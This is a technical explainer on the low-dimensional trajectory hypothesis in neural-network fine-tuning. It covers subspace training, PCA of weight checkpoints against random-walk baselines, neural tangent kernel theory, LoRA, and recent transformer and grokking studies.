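# Low-dimensional subspaces in fine-tuning: whether training paths lie in them, and how to train inside them

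## What it means for fine-tuning to happen in a small subspace

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already has general abilities, usually on a much smaller set of examples of one task. It can change every number inside the network. BERT-base, an early language model used in many experiments in this field, has 110 million of these numbers. Today's leading models have more than a trillion, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines. The low-dimensional landscape hypothesis is, roughly, that the numbers change together in a few dozen fixed patterns. One value for each pattern, measuring how far the numbers have moved along it, is then enough to describe the course of training fairly well. If that is right, it may be possible to train only those few dozen values.

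A network's weights are the numbers that determine which output it computes from a given input. Written one after another, they form the parameter vector θ, a list of D numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, so we can treat θ as a point in a space of D dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distances and right angles in it obey the same formulas.

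The loss is a number that is high when the network does badly on its training examples. The gradient gives, for each of the D weights, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient, and training takes thousands of steps. Fine-tuning begins at the pretrained weights, θ0. In full fine-tuning all D weights may change, so each new task adds another D numbers to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) set out to avoid this storage in *LoRA*. The trajectory is the sequence of points that the weights pass through. In practice it is recorded as a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments, for instance after each pass through the training data.

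### A path that stays in a plane

Suppose a network has only three weights, and its trajectory runs through the four checkpoints (1, 0, 0), (8, 4, 5), (14, 10, 8) and (19, 18, 9). Every weight changes at every step, but all four checkpoints satisfy 2w₁ − w₂ − 2w₃ = 2, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. This equation defines a plane, so the trajectory has only two dimensions even though the network has three weights.

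All three weights change during training, so looking for idle weights would not have revealed the subspace. If any one of them were fixed at 0, training could not reach (19, 18, 9). A relation among the weights stays constant, and their changes can be described by two quantities, each a mixture of all three. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar three-weight example to distinguish its idea from methods that shrink a network by selecting some of its weights.

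A subspace is the set of points one can reach from the origin, where all weights are zero, by moving any distance along a given set of directions. One direction gives a line, two independent directions give a plane, and d independent directions give a d-dimensional subspace. An affine subspace is a subspace shifted so that it passes through some other point. The plane in the example is affine, since it contains the start (1, 0, 0) but misses the origin, where the sum is 0 instead of 2. Fine-tuning starts at θ0 rather than at zero, so the subspaces that matter here are affine too, though most authors just call them subspaces.

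### Training the coordinates instead of the weights

Two numbers specify the network's position in the plane. The directions (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) lie in the plane, are perpendicular and have length 1. Moving 9 units along the first and 3 along the second leads from the start to (8, 4, 5). In these two directions, the four checkpoints have the coordinates (0, 0), (9, 3), (18, 3) and (27, 0).

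The general version of this bookkeeping comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, who used it on networks with random starting weights. Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, apply it to pretrained language models:

θ = θ0 + Pz

Here P is a matrix with D rows and d columns, each column being one direction, and z is a list of d coordinates. Training changes only z and keeps θ0 and P frozen. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues initialize z to zero, so the network starts at θ0. They also scale each column of P to length 1, so changing one coordinate by some amount moves the weights by the same distance.

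To train z one needs the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Raising the coordinate z_j by a small amount raises each weight θ_i by P_ij times that amount, and each of these changes affects the loss at the rate g_i, the i-th entry of the ordinary gradient g. Adding up the contributions gives

∂L/∂z_j = Σ_i P_ij g_i

or, for all the coordinates at once, Pᵀg: P transposed times the full gradient.

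In the three-weight example, suppose the gradient at the start is (−4, −1, 1). Ordinary training with a step size of 1 would move the weights by (4, 1, −1). Multiplying the gradient by Pᵀ gives (−3, 0), so z moves by (3, 0) and the weights move by (2, 2, 1). The difference between the two steps, (2, −1, −2), is perpendicular to the plane. Training in a subspace therefore follows the ordinary gradient minus the part that points out of the subspace. This leaves only d numbers to learn, but it reduces the computer's work much less, because one still has to compute the full gradient before reducing it to d numbers, and P has d times as many entries as the model has weights.

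### Finding the directions in a recorded path

One way to choose P is to draw its columns at random, which gives a random subspace. The other is to record a trajectory and find the directions along which the checkpoints spread out most, which gives a trajectory subspace. The standard way to find these directions is principal component analysis (PCA), which dates back to Pearson and Hotelling in the early twentieth century. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) review it in *Principal component analysis*.

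PCA first subtracts the average of all the checkpoints from each of them. In the example the average is (10.5, 8, 5.5), and the centred checkpoints are (−9.5, −8, −5.5), (−2.5, −4, −0.5), (3.5, 2, 2.5) and (8.5, 10, 3.5). PCA then finds the principal directions. The first is the direction along which the centred checkpoints have the greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. As Jolliffe and Cadima explain, the first d principal directions span the best-fitting d-dimensional subspace, which has the smallest sum of squared distances from the points.

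The computation uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix X into a product USVᵀ. If the rows of X are the centred checkpoints, the columns of V are the principal directions. S contains a singular value for each direction, and the square of that value is the total squared spread of the checkpoints along the direction. U describes how the checkpoints are placed along each direction. For the four checkpoints above, the first two principal directions are the ones already chosen for the plane, with squared singular values of 405 and 9. The third squared singular value is 0 because all four checkpoints lie in the plane.

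Explained variance is the share of the total variance that a direction accounts for, here 405/414 or 97.8% for the first direction and 2.2% for the second. However, the two middle checkpoints lie 3 units off the straight line from start to finish, which is only 27 units long. Because variance uses squared distances, modest detours like these look tiny when the percentage is high. There is no natural cut-off for how much explained variance is enough; Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common one and call it subjective.

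The matrix of covariances between weights has D rows and D columns, or 110 million of each for BERT-base. Li, Tan and colleagues avoid building it by decomposing the matrix of inner products between checkpoints, which has only as many rows as there are checkpoints. Any t points fit into t − 1 dimensions, so 32 checkpoints will always fit into 31 dimensions, whatever the training did. A finding of low dimension is therefore informative only if far fewer than 31 directions cover most of the spread.

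### The hypothesis, and three claims inside it

Li, Tan and colleagues describe the low-dimensional landscape hypothesis as the claim that one can find a subspace to "approximately cover the optimization trajectory". They credit the idea to Gur-Ari (2018), *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, which made the somewhat different observation that, after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly in a very small subspace that itself changes slowly. Over a long run, a subspace that keeps changing can carry the weights through many more directions than it contains at any one moment. The preprint by Li, Tan and colleagues uses "landscape" in its title, but the journal version, *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True* (2023), uses "trajectory". The later name is better because a loss landscape is the loss at every possible setting of the weights, and the hypothesis concerns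 a single path across it.

In practice the hypothesis tends to arrive together with two others. It pays to separate them:

(a) The recorded trajectory lies near a small subspace.

(b) Some small subspace contains a good solution that training can find.

(c) One can identify such a subspace before training on the task in full.

Li, Tan and colleagues state only (a) as their hypothesis, but their main test of it is whether training in a 40-dimensional subspace does about as well as ordinary training, which tests (b). *FedSubMuon* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning one language model across many separate machines, groups results on random subspaces and results on trajectories together as a single "low-dimensionality premise".

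A toy problem from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues shows how (b) can hold without (a). It has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The weights in the first group must sum to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without changing any of the sums, so the solutions form a flat 990-dimensional set. A random ten-dimensional subspace through a random starting point meets that set with probability 1, just as a random line in three-dimensional space meets a given plane.

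This argument does not depend on the path that full training takes. Plain gradient descent on the toy problem does stay within ten dimensions, because the gradient is identical for all the weights in a group, so (a) also holds here. But if the optimiser also added a new, large random offset to the weights at every step, chosen to leave the ten sums unchanged, the loss would fall exactly as before while five hundred checkpoints would scatter over hundreds of directions, with no small subspace near them. The random ten-dimensional subspace would still contain a perfect solution.

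Real networks do not have flat solution sets, but a similar argument applies. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, attribute the success of random subspaces to how large the region of low loss appears from the starting point. The larger it appears, the fewer random directions training needs to reach it. Their calculation does not use the path that full training would have taken. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives the same type of explanation for language models, in which random directions have a good chance of helping because the set of helpful directions is so large.

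Nor does (a) guarantee (b). If a training path lay exactly in a small subspace, its endpoint would be a good solution inside it. If the path is only near the subspace, the subspace may not contain a good solution, because explained variance measures distance between weights, and a small distance can make a large difference to the loss. In *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) found that the gradient lies approximately in the span of the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply, but when they kept only that part of each training step, the loss stopped falling.

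Even together, (a) and (b) do not guarantee (c). Zhang and colleagues take their principal directions from a run of full fine-tuning on the same task, then go back to θ0 and train again inside the subspace. The second run can show that a small subspace was enough, but it saves no work because the first run has already produced a fine-tuned model. Li, Tan and colleagues do somewhat better with image classifiers. They record only part of a normal run and finish in about 30% less time than ordinary training, though the recording takes more than 80% of their total time. There is not yet a theoretical solution either, since according to *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) it remains unclear precisely which subspaces training occupies.

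Random subspaces are the exception, because anyone can draw one without looking at the task. With enough dimensions, they satisfy both (b) and (c). So the harder, practically valuable version of (c) is whether one can identify in advance a subspace as small as those extracted from a recorded run.

### LoRA

The most widely used way of fine-tuning with fewer free parameters is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced at Microsoft. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W0 and adds to it a product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a rank (the width of B) of 8, that means 16,000 free parameters instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. Hu and colleagues were inspired by the work on random subspaces and conjectured that the change fine-tuning makes to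 each matrix has a low rank. LoRA resembles θ0 + Pz, but it learns both factors during training, whereas P is fixed beforehand. The changes LoRA can make also do not form a flat subspace, because the sum of two changes of rank 8 can have rank 16. LoRA needs no recorded trajectory, so it does not depend on claim (a). It also has far more than a few dozen free parameters. Thinking Machines count 3 million in a LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible, for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights.

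## Theoretical reasons to expect a low-dimensional path

Li, Tan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect thousands of training steps in a 110-million-dimensional space to stay near a few dozen directions, though the rule for a training step doesn't guarantee this. They replace the network with a simpler model that is linear in its weights, work out where its weights can move, and argue that they move mostly along a few directions.

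### A network that is linear in its weights

The output f(x, θ) of a network for an input x is a curved function of the weights. Close to the start θ0, a straight-line approximation describes it well:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ0) + ∇f(x, θ0) · (θ − θ0)

Here ∇f(x, θ0) is the gradient of the output, not of the loss, and its D entries give the rate at which the output for x changes with each weight. The approximation can be a complicated function of x, but its gradients with respect to the weights never change during training.

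Li, Tan and colleagues then consider gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each training example pushes the weights along its own output gradient, with a strength that depends on how wrong the output is. If J is the matrix whose rows are these gradients, and e lists the errors (output minus target, for a squared-error loss), the weights move according to

dθ/dt = −Jᵀe

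The errors shrink during training, but J stays fixed, so every update is a linear combination of the same rows. The path therefore spans at most as many dimensions as J has rows, one for each output on each training example. MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, has about 3,700 training examples, so a linear model with BERT-base's 110 million weights and one output could move in at most about 3,700 dimensions, however long it trained.

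The bound still holds when training uses small batches or momentum, because the updates are still mixtures of the rows. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks it by rescaling the step of each weight separately. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, note that early in training Adam roughly follows the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. The signs of a mixture of the rows are generally not a mixture of the rows.

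The bound also becomes vacuous when the model generates text, because the model has one output for every word piece in its vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a thousand responses of 500 word pieces each give 50 billion rows, more than the number of weights in an 8-billion-weight model.

### Why a few directions might dominate

But 3,700 dimensions is still a hundred times more than a few dozen. To get a lower number, Li, Tan and colleagues apply the singular value decomposition from the previous section to the matrix of gradients J instead of the checkpoints, giving J = USVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in weight space, and the columns of U are patterns of error across the training examples. The matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its entry for two examples is the inner product of their gradients, so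 it measures how much a step that improves the output for one example also changes the output for the other. Its eigenvectors are the columns of U, and its eigenvalues λ_i are the squared singular values of J.

With squared error, the errors obey de/dt = −Ke. Along each eigenvector the error then shrinks independently of the others, as

e_i(t) = e_i(0) · exp(−λ_i t)

Learning is fast along the kernel's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Li, Tan and colleagues argue that only a small share of the eigenvalues is large, so one can keep only the d largest singular values of J and describe the path in d dimensions. They infer this steep decay from the shape of the kernel's spectrum in very wide networks, but do not prove it.

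Suppose a model has three weights and two training examples, with output gradients of about (1.58, 1.58, 0.22) and (1.58, 1.58, −0.22). The eigenvalues of K are 10 and 0.1. The eigenvalue of 10 corresponds to the error that the two examples share, which training corrects by moving the first two weights together. The eigenvalue of 0.1 corresponds to the difference between their errors, which training corrects by moving the third weight. Raising the first weight while lowering the second by the same amount changes neither output, so the training path never moves in that direction.

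Suppose that the first output starts 2 too low and the second is correct. The shared error and the difference are then equally large.

| Time | Shared error left | Difference left | Distance moved along first direction | Distance moved along second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 98% | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| end of training | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 4.47 |

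The early path is nearly a straight line along the first direction. After one unit of time, the shared error has almost vanished, while the difference is still at about 90%. By then the path has turned, and the remaining stretch is about ten times as long as the first. Correcting an error e_i(0) takes a total movement of e_i(0)/√λ_i, so a small eigenvalue makes the path longer as well as slowing the correction.

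Keeping only the largest singular values is therefore safe if training stops early, or if the errors along the other eigenvectors were small to begin with. Otherwise the directions that dominate the path depend on how long training lasts. If all the errors start out equal, the weights have moved furthest at time t along directions whose eigenvalues are near 1/t. Along directions with much larger eigenvalues, the weights had only a short distance to move and have already finished. Along those with much smaller eigenvalues, they have barely moved. If the eigenvalues decay steeply, few of them are near 1/t at any time, so the path is still low-dimensional, but its main directions are not always those with the largest eigenvalues.

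### How plausible the assumptions are for fine-tuning

Li, Tan and colleagues name two preconditions, unlimited width (the number of units in a layer) and "lazy" training, and call them "too theoretically ideal". In lazy training, the weights barely move from their starting values, so the gradients stay as they were. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from this limit and adapt their internal representations to the task. Lazy training is a poor description of a network that starts from random weights, because such a network has to build its representations.

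Fine-tuning doesn't help meet the first precondition, because the model's width is finite and fixed. It also violates the classical theory's assumption that the starting weights are random. But small movement is much easier to believe, because the pretrained model already has most of the representations it needs. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) relies on this when it assumes that successful fine-tuning runs stay close to the pretrained weights. Malladi and colleagues formalize this intuition by considering a task on which the pretrained model's error goes to zero as its width goes to infinity. They prove that, under some technical conditions, fine-tuning on such a task becomes linear in this limit, with fixed gradients, because so little error is left to correct.

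### Measuring how linear fine-tuning is

Malladi and colleagues also tested this on RoBERTa-base with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They checked whether the kernel changed during fine-tuning, and whether a linear approximation of the model around its starting weights recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is a lenient threshold. Eight of 14 tasks consistently passed both tests. On MRPC with 64 examples per class, prediction with the fixed kernel reached an F1 score of 79.2, against 82.8 for fine-tuning with gradient descent. On TREC, which involves classifying questions by type, the accuracies were 77.8% and 93.2%.

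A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights can also keep the model close to its starting point. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty and proves an upper bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear version. The proof covers gradient descent with squared error, but the experiments use LoRA on RoBERTa-base with an Adam-type optimiser. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. On SST-2, a task of judging whether a film review is positive, a penalty that held the weights seven times closer to the start made the model only modestly more linear, cutting the divergence from 0.54 to 0.43, and barely changed accuracy, which went from 91.6% to 91.2%.

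Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked an approximate kernel while they trained two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with LoRA to classify the sentiment of financial text. The kernel grew or shrank, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They prove that in that case training follows the initial kernel, at a varying speed and with a bounded disturbance.

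This may fall short of what Li, Tan and colleagues need, because the large eigenvalues dominate the measure. In the three-weight example, the smaller eigenvalue could grow from 0.1 to 1 and the similarity would still be above 0.99. The second error would then shrink ten times as fast, and the path would look quite different. A similarity of 0.99 is therefore good evidence that the fastest directions stay fixed, but only weak evidence that the slow ones do.

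Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on current-style training in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They took publicly released models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, inserted each model's final weights into the linear approximation at its base model, and compared the approximation's predictions with the real model's. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, the KL divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, it was 12.7 and 17.9, so high that the linear version has almost nothing in common with the real model.

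These two supervised runs taught base models to write long chains of reasoning, a much bigger change than learning to label film reviews. That probably explains why they look so different from the LoRA runs on RoBERTa. I suspect the kind of training matters less than how far the run has to change the model. The linear approximation also began to break down in Nguyen and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments when they prolonged training on hard problems.

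A small divergence at the end of a run is also weaker evidence for claim (a) than it looks. It shows that the initial gradients still predict the effect of the final weight change, but not that the path stayed in the span of those gradients. With Adam, the path generally would leave that span.

### Low-rank updates without the linear approximation

A separate line of theory allows the gradients to change during training. It began with deep linear networks, which multiply an input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear step between them. Their output is linear in the input but not in the weights, because the matrices multiply each other. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) showed that learning in such networks stays within a fixed subspace of dimension 2r, where r is the rank of the matrix the network has to learn.

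Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, prove a version of this for gradient descent adjusting L square matrices until their product matches a target of rank r. Each matrix starts as a small multiple of an orthogonal matrix. The first gradient then has rank of about r, so at least d − 2r directions in a d-by-d matrix receive no signal from the target, and this remains true at every later step. Along those directions the matrix only shrinks, by the same factor everywhere, so all the learning takes place in a 2r-by-2r block in each matrix. For three 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and a target of rank 5, that leaves 300 numbers to train instead of 3 million, and training only those follows nearly the same path. Yaras and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they fine-tuned BERT with an added product of three matrices.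 The main directions of the change settled early, and the loss kept falling afterwards.

*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* extends the result to networks with smooth nonlinear activations. For a two-layer network with K outputs, the theorem bounds how much each update can change the first layer outside a block, which is 2K by 2K when the weight matrix is square. The proof requires a frozen second layer, standardised and uncorrelated inputs, and a small orthogonal initialisation. The pattern persisted in experiments with four-layer networks, though it was weaker with Adam and with the newer optimiser Muon.

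However, rank is not the same as the dimension of a path. For a ten-class problem (K = 10), a fixed 2K by 2K block has 400 free parameters, and each layer has its own block. If this theory carried over to a full language model, the path would have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the linear approximation, but its result is about solutions, not the path training takes to reach them. If the rest of the network stays frozen, the loss depends on a change T to a weight matrix only through the product TH, where H holds the inputs that reach that matrix. Among all changes with the same product, a penalty on the size of T's singular values favours one of low rank. The bound on that rank can still be too large to be useful. In BERT-base, whose matrices are often 768 by 768,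 the general bound exceeds 768 once the inputs in H span all their dimensions, so it places no limit on the rank. An earlier bound by Jang and colleagues (2024), which does assume linearity, requires the rank r to satisfy r(r + 1)/2 ≤ the number of examples times the number of outputs. For MRPC with one output, that allows a rank of up to 85.

### Neither a number nor cheap directions

None of these results gives a specific dimension, such as 32. In the linear theory, one could calculate a dimension from the eigenvalues of K, given the length of training, the starting errors and the acceptable error. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed K for 32 training examples at a time and found that the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. This confirms that some directions learn very slowly, but doesn't show how many learn fast. How much of a real path lies in its first few directions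 has to be measured.

In the linear theory, the directions are determined before training, since V depends only on gradients at θ0, but they are hard to compute. For BERT-base and MRPC, J would have about 400 billion entries, or 1.6 terabytes at the usual four bytes each. Iterative methods can find the leading columns of V without storing J, but they need repeated passes over the training data, and 32 columns for an 8-billion-weight model take up about a terabyte. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization*, warn that at the scale of language models, building subspaces from past weights or gradients can take too much memory to be practical.

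*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics* comes closest to a method that needs little compute, because it finds its subspaces from a single forward and backward pass. The paper attaches a small classifier built on those subspaces to VGG-16, a pretrained image network, and trains the whole network. The result came very close to the accuracy of a full-sized classifier, while a classifier of the same size on random subspaces never did better than chance. But the method requires the classifier's weights to start as small orthogonal matrices, and the weights of a pretrained language model do not have that form.

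## What principal component analysis of recorded paths shows

Researchers usually judge how low-dimensional a path is by adding up the explained variance of its leading components. The totals tend to look high. Li, Tan and colleagues report that five components account for over 90% of the variance for ResNet8, a small image classifier. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a 480-weight network to solve a differential equation. Two components accounted for 95.1% of the variance with one form of the loss and 92.2% with another.

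But a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction, would also score highly. Moore and Ahmed (2017) came across this problem while studying the evolution of the H3N2 influenza virus. In *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, they ran PCA on random walks and found most of the variance in a single component. That component's average share of the variance hardly depended on the walk's length or number of dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, corrected several errors in that argument and derived every component's share.

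### The random-walk baseline

In a random walk of n steps, each of length 1, in a space with far more than n dimensions, any two different steps are almost exactly perpendicular, so their inner product is close to zero. The position after t steps is the sum of the first t steps. The positions after 3 and 7 steps share three steps, so their inner product is about 3. In general, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is about min(s, t). PCA can be computed from these inner products alone, so every such walk gives nearly the same result, whichever directions it took.

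What remains is to find the eigenvectors of the n-by-n table with entries min(s, t). Each eigenvector is a pattern over time, u(t), which describes how the path moves back and forth along one component, and its eigenvalue is the squared spread along that component. The inverse of the table is easier to handle. Apart from one corner, it has 2 on the diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere, so it turns u(t) into 2u(t) − u(t−1) − u(t+1). If u is a wave such as cos(ωt), the result is the same wave multiplied by 2(1 − cos ω). The eigenvectors of the table are therefore waves too, with eigenvalues

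λ = 1 / (2(1 − cos ω)) ≈ 1/ω²

Slow waves carry far more variance than fast ones. Subtracting the mean leaves the waves that fit a whole number of half-cycles into the run, cos(πkt/n) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their frequency ω is πk/n, so the variance is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the share of component k is

ρ_k = 6/(π²k²)

The first five principal components of a random walk hold 60.8%, 15.2%, 6.8%, 3.8% and 2.4% of its variance, or 89% in total. The "over 90%" held by five components for ResNet8 is therefore little evidence of structure unless the exact figure is much higher. The first two components of a random walk hold 76%, and those of Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard's small networks hold 16 to 19 points more.

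Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that this result holds for steps drawn from any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the last one, does not change the shares in the limit of a long walk. In a simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 dimensions, the shares matched the formula closely.

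Plots of the path are misleading in the same way. Plotting a random walk's position along one component against its position along another gives one cosine against another, a shape called a Lissajous curve. For the first two components it is a parabola, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. Pure noise therefore produces a smooth arc, which in a plot of a training run can look like an optimiser rounding a bend on its way to a minimum. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes the basic shapes of its plots to deformed Lissajous curves, but treats the differences between models as meaningful.

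### Image models compared with the walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps on ImageNet photographs. They recorded the weights at every step during three 1,500-step periods, at the start, middle and end of training. To make PCA feasible, they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random dimensions. The variances of the components followed the random-walk curve, except that the first component's variance was larger, especially at the end of training.

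This is how a random walk with drift behaves. If every step includes the same small push, the first component lies along the direction of the push, and the other components look like those of an ordinary random walk. The path of ResNet-50 thus had one direction of steady movement and little sign of a few others that stood out from the noise.

Their other model was a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. At the start, its path was more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, the variances beyond the first component had flattened, so the path resembled an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk in a bowl that pulls it back more strongly the further it strays. Such a walk spreads freely at first, then stays at a roughly constant distance from the bottom. If the bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others, the walk stops spreading sooner in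 the steep directions, and the shallow ones come to dominate the PCA. The leading components of a long, noisy run may therefore include directions that barely affect the loss.

*Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) also finds that training is more than noise. ResNet-50's training path repeats its earlier directions much more than a random walk whose steps shrink in the same way.

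### Centred and uncentred analysis

PCA normally centres the checkpoints by subtracting their average. Some studies skip this and use each checkpoint's displacement from the starting weights. Each component's share is then a share of the total squared distance from the start, rather than of the variance around the average. This usually raises the first component's share, because a path that has moved away from its start has a large average displacement, most of which lies along the first component.

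The random-walk baseline rises too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein do not give the uncentred version, so the figures here are a new calculation, but it needs only one change to the derivation above. The displacement is zero at the start, so each wave must begin at zero, and the corner entry of the inverse table makes it level off at the end. The waves that do both are sin(π(k − ½)t/n), the first of which is a quarter of a cycle. Their variances are proportional to 1/(k − ½)², and the sum of these terms over all k is π²/2. The share of component k is therefore

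2/(π²(k − ½)²)

For the first component that is 8/π², or 81%. The second has 9% and the third 3%.

Both baselines are for steps of constant length, but most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which shortens the steps. If the steps shrink linearly to zero, the same method gives a first component of 65% with centring and 89% without.

### A dominant direction in a transformer

Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, trained a language model with 51 million weights from scratch on short stories for 10,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. A tenth of the training sequences instead tested whether the model could recall the value paired with a codeword. At step 4,000, Xu doubled this task's weight in the loss. Xu used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each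 step.

In each of the model's eight blocks of layers, the first uncentred component held 78 to 81% of the squared displacement, and Xu calls the path "overwhelmingly one-dimensional". A random walk with steps of equal length would have 81% in its first component. In this run the learning rate rose for 1,500 steps and then fell along a cosine curve, and a random walk with steps in proportion to it would have about 90%. By this measure the path was no more concentrated in one direction than a random walk, and perhaps less.

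Xu also ran the analysis after scaling every displacement to length 1, so that later checkpoints, which are further from the start, would not count more. The first two components then held 71 to 72% and 12%. For a random walk with equal steps, the corresponding shares are 4/j², where j runs through the zeros of the Bessel function J₀. This gives 69% and 13%, close to what Xu measured.

The angle between early and late movement does distinguish the run from a random walk. The main direction of the first 4,000 steps and that of the remaining 6,000 were about 71 degrees apart. For two separate stretches of a random walk, the angle would be almost exactly 90 degrees, so 71 degrees is evidence that some of the direction persisted. Xu describes the change in direction as a substantial turn and links it to the change in the loss at step 4,000. The early direction is not much use for finding the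 subspace early, because at that angle it captures only a tenth of the squared movement along the late one.

Xu also examined windows of ten successive updates. In 56 of 72 windows, the largest gap between neighbouring singular values was between the first and second, and the first was on average 2.17 times the second. Ten unrelated updates of equal length would have nearly equal singular values. The gap is better evidence of a shared direction than the explained variance of the positions, because a running total of updates looks smooth even when the updates are unrelated.

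The cosine of the angle between single-batch gradients and the main direction was at the noise floor, the level expected of a random direction. Xu gives the noise floor as 0.0004 in one place and about 0.01 in another. For the 3.1 million weights of one block, the expected value is about 0.0005. The combined updates over 200 steps had cosines of 0.15 to 0.32 with the main direction in early training, which Xu describes as 20 to 30 times the noise floor.

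That comparison is not fair, because the updates are part of the path from which PCA computed the direction, so they align with it by construction. In a random walk of T steps, step s has a cosine of

√(2/T) · cos(πs/2T)

with the first uncentred component. With 51 steps this starts at nearly 0.2 and falls towards zero. Xu's peak of 0.32 exceeds it by a factor of less than two. The gradients came from single batches and did not enter the PCA as such, so their result stands. It suggests that one cannot find the main direction by looking at the gradient of one batch.

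### The role of the optimiser and of weight decay

Xu argues that the optimiser creates the dominant direction, and tests this by varying β₂, which sets how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients changes. Lowering β₂ from 0.99 to 0 reduced the first component's share from 69% to 53% when all displacements were scaled to length 1. But the run with β₂ = 0 failed, with weights moving about 1,300 times as far as with β₂ = 0.99 and a best accuracy on the codeword task of 0.5%, compared with 95%. When displacements kept their original lengths, the first component's share in the failed run was 81%, about the same as in the successful runs.

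Xu also replaced AdamW with stochastic gradient descent, with and without momentum. Between steps 600 and 2,000, the first component held 100% in both runs, compared with about 62% for AdamW. Neither run learned much. Their final losses were 5.1 with momentum and 8.1 without, compared with 1.6 for AdamW.

Weight decay probably explains the two perfectly straight paths, which seem to consist almost entirely of the weights shrinking. Acting alone, decay shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, so the network moves in a straight line towards zero. Xu's model has 25 million weights in the matrices under study. If they started with a typical size of 0.02, as is customary for GPT-2-type models, they began about 100 units from zero. With Xu's learning rates and decay settings, decay alone would then have moved the run without momentum about 41 units between steps 600 and 2,000, and the run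 with momentum about 55. Xu measured 40.2 and 54.2.

Weight decay was just as strong in the main AdamW run, where it would have shrunk the starting weights by more than 90% over 10,000 steps. Part of the dominant direction in that run is therefore probably the line from the starting weights to zero, which is known before training begins and contains no information about the task.

### Grokking

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) gives stronger evidence for a low-dimensional path. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on arithmetic modulo 97, saved the attention matrices every 100 steps and ran a centred PCA on each matrix. The first component held 68 to 83% of the variance, compared with the 61% expected for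 a random walk. The runs that grokked were also 5 to 20 standard deviations above simulated random walks.

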